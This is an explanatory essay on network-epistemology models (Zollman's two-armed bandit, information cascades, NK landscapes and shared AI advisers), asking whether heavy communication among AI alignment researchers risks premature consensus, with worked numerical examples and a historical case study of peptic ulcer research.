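# Does Too Much Communication Cause Premature Consensus in AI Alignment Research?

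## How a research community is modelled as a network

Network epistemology studies how the pattern of communication in a group affects what its members come to believe. It began in economics, with a model that Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. It reached the philosophy of science in 2007, when Zollman used their model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* to ask how widely scientists should share experimental results. The usual tool is the agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple decision-makers follow fixed rules while the modeller observes how the group behaves. Experimenters can rearrange who talks to whom among five or ten people, but Zollman points out in *Beliefs and Social Networks* that doing the same with ten thousand would be difficult.

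In simulations from 2007, some communities found the truth more often when their members saw fewer of their colleagues' results. Communities that share more results risk premature consensus, or lock-in, in which they settle on an inferior option before testing the better one enough, and then stop testing the better one. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, may be prone to this because the field is small and its members read the same forums, follow some of the same people and often work at a few companies. Whether this communication actually pushes the field into premature consensus depends on how the models work and how closely alignment research resembles them.

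### Points, links and density

A network diagram has a point for each person and a line, or link, between any two people who communicate. In the models most relevant here, a link means only that two researchers see the results of each other's experiments. The links don't change over time, and researchers don't pass on other people's results. Zollman's simulated scientists also don't infer anything from a colleague's choice of experiment, though it might reveal what the colleague had learned from others. Results from a distant part of the network therefore affect a researcher only indirectly, by changing which experiments someone closer chooses to run.

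Models of research communities often use one of a few network shapes. In a complete network, everyone is linked to everyone else. In a cycle, people form a ring and each is linked only to two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with an added person at the centre who is linked to everyone. A star has the central person but no ring, so the others hear only from the centre. The person at the centre of a wheel or star is a hub, which is a person or institution with far more links than most others in the network. Other models use loosely joined clusters, such as the "clumpy" network in Weatherall and O'Connor's *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), which has two complete groups joined by a single link. Real social networks are less regular than any of these, though many contain tight cliques with few links to the outside.

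Density is the share of all possible links in a network that actually exist. Ten people could each have links to nine others, which makes 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible links (the halving avoids counting each one twice). A cycle of ten has 10 links, so its density is 10/45, or about 0.22. The same sum for the other shapes gives this:

| Ten people arranged as | Links | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 9 | 0.20 |
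| Cycle | 10 | 0.22 |
| Wheel (nine in the ring, one hub) | 18 | 0.40 |
| Two clusters of five, one link between them | 21 | 0.47 |
| Complete network | 45 | 1.00 |

A network's density does not depend on how its links are arranged. The star is the sparsest network in the table, with only the nine links needed to connect ten people, yet its hub reaches everybody at once. The wheel and the pair of clusters have similar densities, but a misleading result from the wheel's hub reaches all ten people in one round, while one from almost anyone in the clusters reaches only five. Anyone who blames "too much communication" for a bad consensus therefore has to say whether the problem is the number of links or their distribution.

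### The two-armed bandit

A two-armed bandit, named after the slang term "one-armed bandit" for a slot machine, is a repeated choice between two options with uncertain success rates, where people learn about an option only when someone tries it. In simpler models, a belief passes from person to person like a virus. Philosophers of science have tended to avoid these simpler models because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, the individuals in them gather no evidence from the world.

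Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, set out the standard version. Option A is established, an old medical treatment for instance, and everyone knows that it succeeds half the time. Option B is new. It succeeds either slightly more often (0.5 + ε) or slightly less often (0.5 − ε). The researchers know the size of ε but not which of the two rates is the true one, and the modeller has secretly made B the better option. A run then goes like this:

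1. Each researcher starts with a random credence between 0 and 1, the probability she gives to B's being better.
2. Those with a credence above 0.5 work on B. Those below it work on A.
3. Each researcher tries her chosen option n times and counts the successes.
4. She looks at her own count and at the counts of her network neighbours.
5. She revises her credence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, and returns to step 2.

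The run stops when everyone's credence that B is better has dropped below 0.5, or when everyone's credence is above a threshold close to 1. Weatherall and colleagues set that threshold at 0.99, and Zollman sets it at 0.9999.

Step 5 is easier to follow with odds in place of probabilities. A credence of 0.6 is odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. After s successes and f failures with option B, Bayes' rule comes down to

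$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{s-f}$$

so only the surplus of successes over failures counts. Take ε = 0.05 and a researcher with a credence of 0.6 who tries B ten times and sees three successes and seven failures. The multiplier is (0.55/0.45) to the power of −4, about 0.45. Her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67 and her credence to 0.40, and next round she works on A. Luck this bad is not especially rare. B really does succeed 55% of the time in this example, and it will still produce three or fewer successes in ten about one time in ten.

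Her neighbours see the same ten trials. Any neighbour who began the round with a credence between 0.5 and about 0.69 will also drop below 0.5, unless other results from that round offset these trials.

### How a community gets stuck

Someone whose credence has dropped below 0.5 works on A, which succeeds half the time whether B is good or bad, so she learns nothing about B from her own results. She can still learn from neighbours who are working on B, and a run of good results from them may lead her to return to it. But once everyone in the network has given up B, no one produces new results about it, so credences stop changing and the population, in Zollman's words, "will never escape" working on A.

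Wrongly favouring A is more dangerous than wrongly favouring B, because people who favour B keep testing it and the results tend to correct them, while people who favour A run no tests that could reveal their mistake. Weatherall (2025) notes in a set of lecture slides, *Introduction to Network Epistemology*, that a researcher working alone fails more than half the time, because half of all random starting credences are already below 0.5 and unlucky results mislead some of the researchers who start higher. Colleagues improve her chances because one of them is probably still testing B when she has stopped. A community needs transient diversity, a variety of approaches that lasts long enough for the community to find the best one and then gives way to agreement.

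The simulated researchers honestly report every result and update on it correctly, but they always pick whichever option looks best at the moment. Weatherall points out that lock-in depends on this short-sightedness. If the researchers occasionally try the option they think is worse, the group always ends up with the truth. This is a large qualification, since real scientists sometimes work on ideas they think will probably fail.

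Zollman also worried about the assumptions that everyone already knows exactly how good A is and that B can have only a few possible success rates, all known in advance. Some real choices come close to this, such as a farmer's choice between a familiar crop and a new seed. For choices that don't, modellers use a richer version in which researchers estimate both success rates from running tallies. Suppose a researcher's tally is three successes in six tries for A and one in four for B, so she picks A. Her estimate for A then stays near a half, and her estimate for B stays at a quarter, however good B is, until someone she hears from tries it. In this version she could still switch to B, because a long losing streak could bring her estimate for A below a quarter, but each further trial of A makes that less likely.

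### Information cascades

The bandit model is easy to confuse with the information cascade, an older idea from economics. People often see what others chose without seeing the evidence behind the choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) say in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* that a cascade occurs when a person does best to act regardless of her own private information.

In their example, people decide one after another whether to adopt something, and each has a private signal that is right with probability p, which is somewhat more than 1/2. Ann goes first and follows her signal, so Bob can work out what it was from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose Ann and Bob have both adopted. Even if Carol's signal is against adopting, their two adoptions outweigh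 it, so she adopts whatever her signal is. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her is in the same position.

The group loses nearly all of its information this way. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the chance that the cascade is correct as p(p+1) / [2(1−p+p²)]. If signals are right 60% of the time, the chance is about 63%, hardly better than each person deciding alone. If everyone had shown their signals as well as their choices, a large enough group would almost surely have been right.

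Publishing the evidence therefore corrects a cascade. In the bandit model, neighbours already see one another's evidence, and the problem arises when nobody produces any more of it. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish the failure to pool what people privately know from the failure to explore, and they place Bala and Goyal's work under the second. A community can suffer from both. A student who joins a research programme because respected people have joined it may be part of a cascade, while one who leaves a programme after reading its discouraging results is behaving like a researcher in the bandit model. The two may look alike from outside, but the first needs to hear more of other people's reasons, and the second might have done better to hear a little less from others.

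### The alignment field

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want, including systems whose work people can no longer check directly. The field is divided into research agendas, each a set of related problems and methods that a group pursues as its route to safe AI. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, classifies these agendas. One kind teaches models objectives that match human ones, for example by training them on people's ratings of their answers. Another, scalable oversight, looks for ways to supervise work that nobody can practically evaluate, for example by having AI systems debate each other. Interpretability researchers study what goes on inside a model. A pragmatic branch of interpretability, described in *Shallow Review of Technical AI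 Safety, 2025* (2025), no longer tries to reverse-engineer the whole model and uses lightweight tools to look for specific dangers such as hidden goals. Other researchers build evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. Agent foundations, an older line of research, uses mathematics and philosophy to study what an ideal reasoning agent is. Effort is uneven across problems. The *Shallow Review* counts 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values and six that address the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist shutdown or modification.

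Alignment researchers exchange ideas in a small number of places. LessWrong is a public discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective sister site for technical work. Formal papers mostly appear as preprints on arXiv. Much of the research happens inside AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where colleagues can talk more freely to one another than to outsiders. Many newcomers enter through fellowships that pair them with an established mentor for a few months. In network terms, a forum that everyone reads comes close to a complete network, a company is a cluster, and a much-followed mentor is a hub. The bandit model has also been discussed on LessWrong, where the post *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* rebuilds a version of it in Python. A commenter there suggested that the whole community would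 probably converge faster if believers in A tried B once in a while.

### Cut links, keep them, or look elsewhere

Researchers disagree about what a field like this should do about its communication. One position is to cut links between researchers. Zollman concluded that when accuracy matters above all else, communities of more isolated researchers are preferable, because a run of bad luck then misleads only a few people while others keep testing the new option. These communities also learn more slowly, because good results take longer to spread.

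Defenders of open communication doubt that the benefits of restricting it outweigh the drawbacks. Even Weatherall, who presents the effect as real, says it becomes very weak when the better option is much better than the alternative, the network is large or the experiments are good. If alignment research meets any of those conditions, isolating researchers would slow them down with very little benefit.

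The remaining position is that the problem is conformity and unequal influence, rather than the number of links. Weatherall and O'Connor add conformity bias to the model, meaning a preference for doing what one's contacts do, separate from the evidence they share. They find that this bias generally makes a community less likely to settle on the better option. In models where people pool opinions, Zollman finds that highly unequal connections are the danger because they give the best-connected people too much weight. On this view, alignment researchers could keep all their forums, and should worry more about how readily they follow the crowd or a few prominent people.

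## The case that fewer links prevent premature consensus

Zollman illustrates the argument for cutting links with four medical researchers (call them Alice, Ben, Clara and Dora) who can each work on an established treatment or a new one. The new treatment is better, though none of them knows it. Alice and Ben think it probably isn't, so they work on the established one. Clara and Dora think it probably is, so they test it, and both get slightly discouraging results. Each of these results has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

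By Bayes' rule, one such result multiplies a person's odds by 0.4/0.6, or 2/3, and two multiply them by 4/9. Dora starts with a credence of 0.66, or odds of 1.94. If she sees both results, her odds fall to 0.86 and her credence to 0.46, and she gives up the new treatment. If she sees only her own, her odds fall to 1.29 and her credence to 0.56, and she tests it again.

| Researcher | Credence at the start | After seeing both results | After seeing only her or his own |
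|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 (ran no test) |
| Ben | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.49 (ran no test) |
| Clara | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Dora | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

With full sharing, all four end up below 0.5 and permanently abandon the better treatment. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or about one in six.

A second test doesn't guarantee that Dora will keep going. Suppose that every later experiment is as informative as the first, so that a good result has a probability of 0.6 and multiplies the odds by 1.5. The chance that bad results will ever outnumber good ones by k is then (0.4/0.6)^k. Clara gives up when bad results are one ahead, which has a chance of 2/3, and Dora when they are two ahead, which has a chance of 4/9. If the two work in isolation, the treatment is abandoned only when both quit, which has a chance of 2/3 × 4/9, or about 0.30. If all four share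 everything, they see the same results, and everyone has quit once bad results are two ahead. The chance of that is 4/9, or about 0.44.

Under complete isolation, Alice and Ben would never hear that the new treatment works, because they run no tests of it. Zollman therefore recommends limiting information while keeping the network connected, so that good news can eventually reach everyone without bad news reaching everyone in the same week.

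### The royal family

Bala and Goyal, the economists who devised the model, had already found a case in which extra links do harm. In *Learning from Neighbors* (1996), an early version of their 1998 article, they place infinitely many people along a line. Each person sees her own results and those of the neighbour on either side. They then add a "royal family" of five people whose results everybody sees.

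Suppose the new option succeeds 60% of the time and everyone starts with a credence in it between 0.5 and 0.69, so everyone tries it once in the first round. The chance that all five royals fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%. If they do, each person on the line has seen at least five failures, and at most three successes from herself and her neighbours. A surplus of two failures is enough to push any credence in that range below 0.5, so the whole population gives up the new option at once, including people who succeeded and saw both neighbours succeed. Adding more people to the line doesn't lower the 1% chance, because it depends only on the royals.

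Without the royal family, the line settles on the better option with certainty. The proof relies on people who sit far enough apart that no two of them see any of the same results. Each of them, if she starts out confident enough, has some chance λ of never seeing enough bad luck to make her give up the better option. The chance that N of them all give it up is then at most (1 − λ)^N. If λ is 0.1, this bound is about 0.35 for ten people and 0.005 for fifty, and it approaches zero as N grows. One person who never gives up the better option is enough to bring everyone to it, because her neighbours keep seeing her successes until they do as well as she does, and their neighbours then learn from them in the same way. Bala and Goyal also simulated finite rings with no royal family, and the chance of failure fell roughly exponentially as the rings got bigger.

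The people in the model never plan ahead or consider what a neighbour's choice reveals, but strategic agents, who take the future into account, can also fail to learn the truth. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) found this in a version of the royal family where no one's private evidence can be overwhelmingly strong.

Zollman had two other reservations about the result. Real communities are finite, and in a finite community everyone could be unlucky, even without a royal family. A royal family also both adds links and distributes them very unequally, so the comparison can't show whether the harm comes from the number of links or from the prominence of a few people.

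### What the simulations found

To separate the two, Zollman simulated the cycle, the wheel and the complete network, with 10,000 runs for each success rate. The wheel's hub represents the royal family. At every community size he tried, the cycle reached the truth most often, the wheel came second and the complete network came last. Nobody stands out in a complete network, yet it did worse than the wheel, so the hub's prominence can't be the only reason the wheel did worse than the cycle. Philosophers use the term "Zollman effect" for the margin by which a sparse network reaches the correct belief more often than a dense one.

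Three networks are too few to generalise from, so Zollman then tested every network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density predicted success better than any other common measure of a network's shape. Only clustering, the degree to which a person's contacts are also linked to one another, improved the prediction further, and more clustering went with less success. How unequally the links were distributed had no correlation with success, though this holds for people who share evidence, not for people who pool opinions. In four of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have cut the community in two.

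Zollman then compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. When the people testing the new option got worse results than they expected, about four times as many people changed their choice in the complete network as in the other. When only one person was still testing the new option, she was nearly three times as likely in the complete network to have stopped by the next round without anyone taking her place. Both networks produce just one new experiment in that round, so the difference must come from what people already believed. The last tester in a complete network has seen all the bad results that drove the others away, and her own credence is probably not far above 0.5, while the last tester in a sparse network has missed many of those results and can keep testing after another bad one.

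Missing links also slow the spread of accurate results. The complete network took far fewer rounds to reach the truth than the cycle, with the wheel in between. The gap widens in larger communities, because complete networks get faster as they grow while cycles and wheels get slower. In Zollman's plot of the six-person networks, the success rates all lie between 80% and 90%, while the average time to success varies between 200 and 1,400 rounds. Fewer links therefore bring a modest gain in reliability but can make a community much slower. The exact percentages mean little, since they depend on how much better Zollman made the new option, but the ranking of the cycle, wheel and complete network stayed the same when he varied this.

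The trade-off is somewhat worse for sparse networks than these figures suggest, because all of these runs assume that the new option is better. When the old option is better, every connected community eventually settles on it, because people who wrongly favour the new one keep testing it and learn that it is worse. Extra links then only save time. So if half of all new ideas are improvements, a sparse network is more likely to reach the right answer in half of the cases and is slower in all of them. Zollman accepts that speed will sometimes matter more. In a survey of the field 18 years later, Zollman (2025) calls the general relationship between network structure and belief "quite complex".

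The argument is attractive, despite the drawback, because it requires little of individual researchers. Philosophers had long worried that if all scientists reason well from the same evidence, they will all pick the same theory, leaving nobody to check the others. Philip Kitcher and Michael Strevens answered that the reward system prevents this. Credit goes to whoever succeeds first, so a scientist can benefit from working on a theory that she thinks is probably wrong, because few others are competing for it. Scientists in Zollman's communities don't need such a motive. Each works on whatever looks best to her, and they spread themselves over both options because they have seen different results. But each then works without results that she would have found useful, and somebody would have to arrange this.

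### Stubborn researchers

In 2010 Zollman repeated the comparison in the richer version of the model, where researchers keep a running tally for each option. Each researcher begins with a prior that works like a number of imaginary earlier tries. Someone whose prior is worth α successes and β failures, and who then sees s successes in n real tries, estimates the success rate as

$$\frac{\alpha+s}{\alpha+\beta+n}$$

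Zollman drew each α and β at random between 0 and 4. The two true rates were 0.5 and 0.499, and every researcher made 1,000 tries per round, so the observed results outweighed the priors almost immediately. The cycle was again the most reliable network and the complete network the least. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the simpler model's assumptions about what researchers know in advance.

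He then made the researchers more stubborn by raising the upper limit on α and β into the thousands. With seven researchers in each network and a limit of about 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network did almost equally well. At much higher limits, the order reversed and the complete network did best by a wide margin.

Stubborn researchers need a great deal of evidence to change their minds, and in a sparse network they see very little of it. Suppose a researcher's prior for the worse option is equivalent to 6,000 successes and 1,000 failures, and she already knows that the better option's success rate is 0.5. Her estimate for the worse option starts at 0.86 and must fall below 0.5 before she switches. Because the worse option succeeds 49.9% of the time, this takes about 2.5 million tries. She needs 2,500 rounds if she sees only her own results, but about 360 if she sees the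 results of seven people who are all working on that option.

Zollman stopped each run after 10,000 rounds. By then, many more of the communities that were both sparse and stubborn had not agreed, which he counted as failure. Either sparse links or stubbornness can make diversity last long enough to be useful, but together they make it last too long.

*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* treats sparse networks as one of many ways to keep a group considering different solutions before it settles on one. Others include people's reluctance to change what they are doing and errors in passing solutions on. A community that already has one of these may not need another, which weakens the case for cutting links in particular. If alignment researchers hold strong, differing views about which agendas are promising and are slow to give them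 up, cutting their links might only stop them from ever reaching agreement.

### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example was research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. In the usual account, doctors at the end of the nineteenth century suspected two main causes, bacteria and excess stomach acid. In 1954 a prominent American gastroenterologist, Eddy Palmer, reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people. His staining method does not show the relevant species well. Research on the bacterial theory nearly stopped, and for about three decades doctors treated ulcers by reducing acid. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers. Colleagues were so slow to believe them that Marshall drank a solution of the bacterium, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.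 The two won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

On this account, Palmer's study affected ulcer research the way two unlucky results affected Alice, Ben, Clara and Dora. The study was honest, convincing and widely read. Zollman suggested that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read the study, or if more of them had been too stubborn to believe it. Both changes together would have been just as bad, and doctors might still disagree about the theory.

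But hardly anyone seems to have been working on bacteria by 1954. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the eleven years before Palmer's study. Only four mention bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discusses the idea in any detail, while 145 of the 162 contain the letters "acid". Palmer can't have turned researchers away from the bacterial theory if they had already dropped it.

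Radomski and colleagues list other things that counted against the bacterial theory. Its early supporters had blamed the wrong microbes, and other researchers could not reproduce their findings. An operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work well. During the Second World War, ulcers became common among soldiers, and many doctors attributed them to stress. By the 1940s some researchers thought that several causes acted together, so the choice was not simply between bacteria and acid.

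They also doubt that the usual story was ever plausible, because a widely read study has more readers who might notice its flaws. Palmer cited a 1940 paper that had already stressed the importance of using a different stain. This kind of correction can't happen in the bandit model, where unlucky results spread along the links but nobody looks at a colleague's experiment and points out that she used the wrong method.

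This search covered only English-language papers from a single database, and it can't show how or when the bacterial theory lost its following. Perhaps the failed attempts to reproduce the early findings had the effect that Zollman attributed to Palmer, but nobody has shown that the theory would have survived if fewer doctors had heard about those failures. Radomski and colleagues also had trouble thinking of a replacement example. In a suitable case, a community would have abandoned the better theory almost entirely, and would have done so because misleading results had spread widely rather than out of dogmatism or some other bias. Scientists neglected Mendel's genetics and Wegener's theory of continental drift for a long time, but it isn't clear that widespread misleading results were the reason in either case. Usually a misleading result starts a controversy, and some people keep working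 on the better theory.

The argument for fewer links currently has no good historical example to support it. The mechanism could still be real, because other influences could easily hide it in the historical record. But while the models show how a community could go wrong by sharing too much, they don't show that this has happened.

### Too much evidence from like-minded people

A more recent and quite different model also supports limiting communication. In *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026) simulate 100 honest, cooperative people trying to work out which of two claims is true. Each starts with one piece of evidence and knows how reliable it is. On average, a piece of evidence favors the true claim 59% of the time, so a large minority begin on the wrong side. People then meet in pairs, and one sends the other up to k pieces of evidence. The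 sender picks her most reliable pieces and divides them between the two claims according to how strongly she believes each.

The crucial ingredient is homophily, the tendency to interact with people who are similar to oneself. Stein and colleagues make the chance that two people meet proportional to

$$(1-|\text{difference between their credences}|)^h$$

where h runs from 0, which means that people mix at random, to 10. Consider someone with a single misleading piece of evidence of average quality. Her credence in the true claim is 0.41, while that of someone with a correct piece is 0.59. When h is 10, she is already about seven times as likely to meet a given person on her own side as a given person on the other. Suppose that she and two others on her side pool their evidence, which brings each of them down to 0.25, and that three people on the other side do the same and rise to 0.75. The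 ratio is now about a thousand to one. If k is large, people pass on more evidence at each meeting, and the two sides move apart sooner.

The population split into two confident camps when homophily was strong and k was large, and its average belief was further from the truth than under any other combination. When k was small, the population did moderately well with or without homophily. When k was large and there was no homophily, everyone reached the truth. Across all settings, a larger k made the population more accurate on average. According to the study's regression estimates, a larger k reduced accuracy only when homophily was far above average.

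These people apply Bayes' rule correctly to each piece of evidence they receive, but they ignore that the sender chose it and that a sender who favours one claim will mostly send evidence for that claim. A reasoner who allowed for this would be harder to mislead.

In Zollman's model, a community reaches a mistaken consensus because everyone stops testing the better option and so produces no more evidence about it. In the model that Stein and colleagues use, nobody runs any experiments after the start. The community as a whole has enough evidence to get the right answer, but the people who began on the wrong side don't receive enough of it, so the disagreement lasts. The remedies also conflict. Free exchange among people who mix at random gives the best results in Stein and colleagues' model, whereas sharing everything with everyone gave the worst in Zollman's simulations.

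Zollman's argument for fewer links applies to alignment research if researchers are close to agreeing on one agenda and are about to stop working on the others. But if they have already divided into camps that mostly read their own members' work, cutting the links between the camps would probably make things worse.

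## The case from copying successful work among many possible approaches

The researchers in Zollman's simulations choose between two options and can give up the better one after a run of bad luck. Most fields have far more than two possible approaches, and researchers can also get stuck when one team's success leads others to drop their own work and copy it. Landscape models represent this by having researchers search many approaches of varying quality, where they can get stuck on one that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. The name comes from picturing quality as height, with similar approaches close together and the best one at the top of the highest peak.

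### The NK landscape

A widely used version, the NK landscape, began as a model of how genes interact. An approach is a list of N yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2^N possible approaches, or just over a million when N is 20. Each decision contributes something to the quality of the whole, and how much it contributes also depends on K of the other decisions. The quality of an approach is the average contribution:

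$$f(d)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varphi_i(d_i;\,S_i)$$

Here d_i is the answer to decision i, S_i is the set of answers to the K decisions it depends on, and φ_i is the contribution of decision i. The modeller draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of these answers. If K is 0, researchers can settle each decision separately and combine the best answers. When K is larger, a change that improves one contribution may lower several others.

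Take an invented case with N = 3 and K = 1. A team that studies the insides of AI models has to decide whether to use a large model, whether to automate the analysis, and whether to look for one specific danger instead of explaining the whole model. Using a large model pays off only with automation, because nobody can work through one by hand. Automation pays off only if there is something specific to search for. Looking for a specific danger pays off only in a large model, because a small one may not have it. Suppose each decision contributes as follows:

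| Answer to the decision | Answer to the one it depends on | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

A team that answers no three times scores 0.60. If it changes any one answer, the contributions become 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and its score falls to 0.37. Two yeses score 0.47 and three score 0.90. So a team that starts with three noes, tries changing one answer at a time and keeps only improvements will never move, even though three yeses would score much higher. A team that starts with two yeses always reaches three, because the third yes is the only change that raises its score. For a team that starts with one yes, every change raises the score, but one of the three leads to three noes, where the team gets stuck. If all eight starting points are equally likely, the chance of getting stuck is 1/8 + 3/8 × 1/3, or one in four.

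Now suppose teams can copy each other. Three teams start with no yeses, one yes and two yeses, and score 0.60, 0.37 and 0.47. If all three see one another's scores, the two lower-scoring teams immediately copy the team with 0.60, and no team ever finds the best combination, although one was a single step away from it.

Suppose instead that the teams stand in a row in that order and see only their neighbours. In the first round, the team with two yeses sees a neighbour doing worse, so it tries a random change and has a one-in-three chance of reaching 0.90. If it fails, its neighbour will by then have copied the team with 0.60, and it will copy its neighbour. A longer delay would improve its chances. If it got four tries before the 0.60 approach reached it, its chance of finding the 0.90 approach would be 1 − (2/3)^4, or about 80%, and the other teams would then copy it.

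Nobody in this example saw a misleading result, since the approach that everyone copied really was worth 0.60. Bigger experiments therefore wouldn't have helped, although they might have in the bandit model.

### Fast and slow networks

*The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2005), an early version of their 2007 article, simulates this process on NK landscapes. Each simulated person copies their most successful contact if that contact is doing better than they are, and otherwise tries changing one decision. The paper compares a complete network with a lattice, in which each person sees only those nearby.

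On complex problems, the complete network did better than the lattice early on and worse later. Its members quickly adopt the best of their starting approaches, which raises the average, but soon they are all searching around the same peak. People far apart in the lattice climb different peaks for a while, and one of those peaks may be higher. Copying more often had the same effect as adding links. Simple problems have only one peak, which everyone eventually reaches, so there is no trade-off and the fastest network is best.

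Lazer and Friedman's scoring enlarges the gap between networks. They divided each score by the highest possible score and raised the result to the eighth power, so that most approaches would be mediocre and only a few very good. This doesn't change anyone's choices, because the approaches keep the same ranking. In the example above, the dead end is worth two thirds of the best combination, but after the same adjustment it would be worth about 4%.

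### Harder and easier landscapes

In *Scientific Networks on Data Landscapes*, Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the difficulty of the search. They put about 50 researchers on a line of possible hypotheses, such as doses of a drug. Most of the line slopes towards a broad hump that peaks at 0.85, while a narrow spike reaches 0.95. Each round, researchers move halfway towards the hypothesis of their most successful contact, with a small random error. A community succeeds if anyone reaches a point on the spike that is higher than the top of the hump.

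Grim and colleagues made the problem harder by thinning the spike without narrowing its base. At one moderate setting, a ring of researchers succeeded in 60% of runs and a complete network in 18%. The gap narrowed on the hardest landscapes because hardly any network found the spike. Sparse communication therefore helped most on moderately difficult problems.

The base of the spike covers a tenth of the line. If 50 researchers start at random points, the chance that nobody starts there is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A complete network fails four times out of five, nearly always because someone who started low on the slope of the spike left it to follow a colleague at a higher point on the hump.

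These results also depend on details that would be hard to know about a real field. When Grim and colleagues moved the spike to the exact centre of the line, the ring's success rate at another setting rose from just over 70% to more than 95%. Researchers who moved from one side of the hump towards the other now tended to land on the spike. The complete network improved only slightly. A star did better than a wheel before the move and worse after it.

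The network may matter less in larger communities. Grim and colleagues also simulated 1,000 researchers with an average of ten contacts each, and rewired their links from an orderly ring to a completely random network. At least one researcher found the spike in over 90% of runs, however they were linked. They didn't test a complete network of that size, so this doesn't show that a large field can share everything safely.

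### What people copy

In the simulations so far, everyone copies the most successful person they can see. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) compares this with copying the most common approach. It gives 100 simulated people an NK landscape with N = 15 and K = 7. In each round, a person looks at three contacts and picks either their best approach or the one most of them use. She adopts it if it beats her own, and otherwise tries changing one decision.

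Networks that spread information slowly ended up with better approaches when people copied the best approach, but fast networks did better when people copied the most common one. In all ten networks, copying the most common approach did better than copying the best.

Suppose a fraction p of the community uses a certain approach, and a researcher looks at three people at random. She will see at least one user with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and two or more with probability 3p² − 2p³. If 5% use the approach, these chances are about 14% and 0.7%, so someone who copies the best work she sees is about twenty times as likely to have a chance to copy it as someone who waits for a majority. If 70% use it, the chances are 97% and 78%. Waiting for a majority therefore slows an approach's spread while it is rare, which gives people time to search for themselves, and slows it much less once it is common.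 A fast network then helps spread good approaches that have already gained enough users to form these majorities.

Barkoczi and Galesic's simulated agents copy the most common approach but never adopt one that scores worse than their own, so their copying differs from conformity bias.

The number of links also explains less here than it did in Zollman's simulations. In nine of the ten networks, each person had 19 contacts, so those nine all had a density of about 0.19 and differed only in how the links were arranged. Barkoczi and Galesic suggest that their result explains why slow networks did better in earlier simulations while fast ones did better in an experiment with human participants.

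Communication also lets people collaborate. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) studied groups whose members could copy one another or work together to find solutions they would not have found alone. Sparse networks did better when people mostly copied, and highly connected ones did better when they mostly collaborated. Groups in highly connected networks could benefit from both by collaborating first and copying later. If alignment researchers use their forums mainly to improve one another's unfinished ideas, closing the forums would be a mistake even on a very rugged landscape.

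### When everyone asks the same AI

An AI system can spread an approach even among people who have no contact with each other. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 researchers on NK landscapes with 20 decisions, mostly with K = 9. An AI adviser can help with ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data, but not with the other ten, such as how to recruit patients for a trial. Each researcher has the expertise to change only some of the 20 decisions on her own, usually ten.

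In each round, a researcher copies her most successful contact with a probability of 0.1 or 0.2. Otherwise she either consults the adviser or tries changing one decision within her expertise. She adopts only what improves her score, but every attempt uses up the round. Fazelpour and colleagues compare three kinds of adviser with a community that has none:

| Adviser | What the researcher receives | If the two sets of decisions are independent | If they are closely linked |
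|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The current leader's answers to all ten decisions | Helps at low to moderate use | No real help, and harmful at heavy use |
| Randomised | The answers of someone picked at random from the top tenth | Helps even at heavy use | No real help, and harmful at heavy use |
| Personalised | The one change that would most improve her own approach | Helps, but slightly less than randomised advice | Helps substantially |

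The separation between the two sets is measured by the share of dependencies that stay within a set, counting each decision's dependence on itself. With K = 9, a share of 0.8 means that a decision depends on an average of eight decisions in its own set and two in the other. Uniform advice gave reliable gains when the share was at least 0.8 and researchers didn't use the advice too much. At 0.7 or below, the advice at best made no difference.

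Uniform advice also cut diversity by about a quarter on average. Fazelpour and colleagues measured this by counting the decisions on which each pair of researchers differed and adding up the average over time. Nearly every community in the study eventually settled on a single approach, with or without AI. The adviser did harm when it made communities settle before they had found a good approach.

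The example with three decisions shows two ways uniform advice goes wrong. Suppose the adviser covers model size and automation but not the choice of a specific danger. A team has answered yes to those two decisions and no to the third, and scores 0.47. The current leader has answered no to all three and scores 0.60. The adviser recommends the leader's answers on the two decisions it covers. The team accepts because this raises its score to 0.60, and it is then stuck at three noes.

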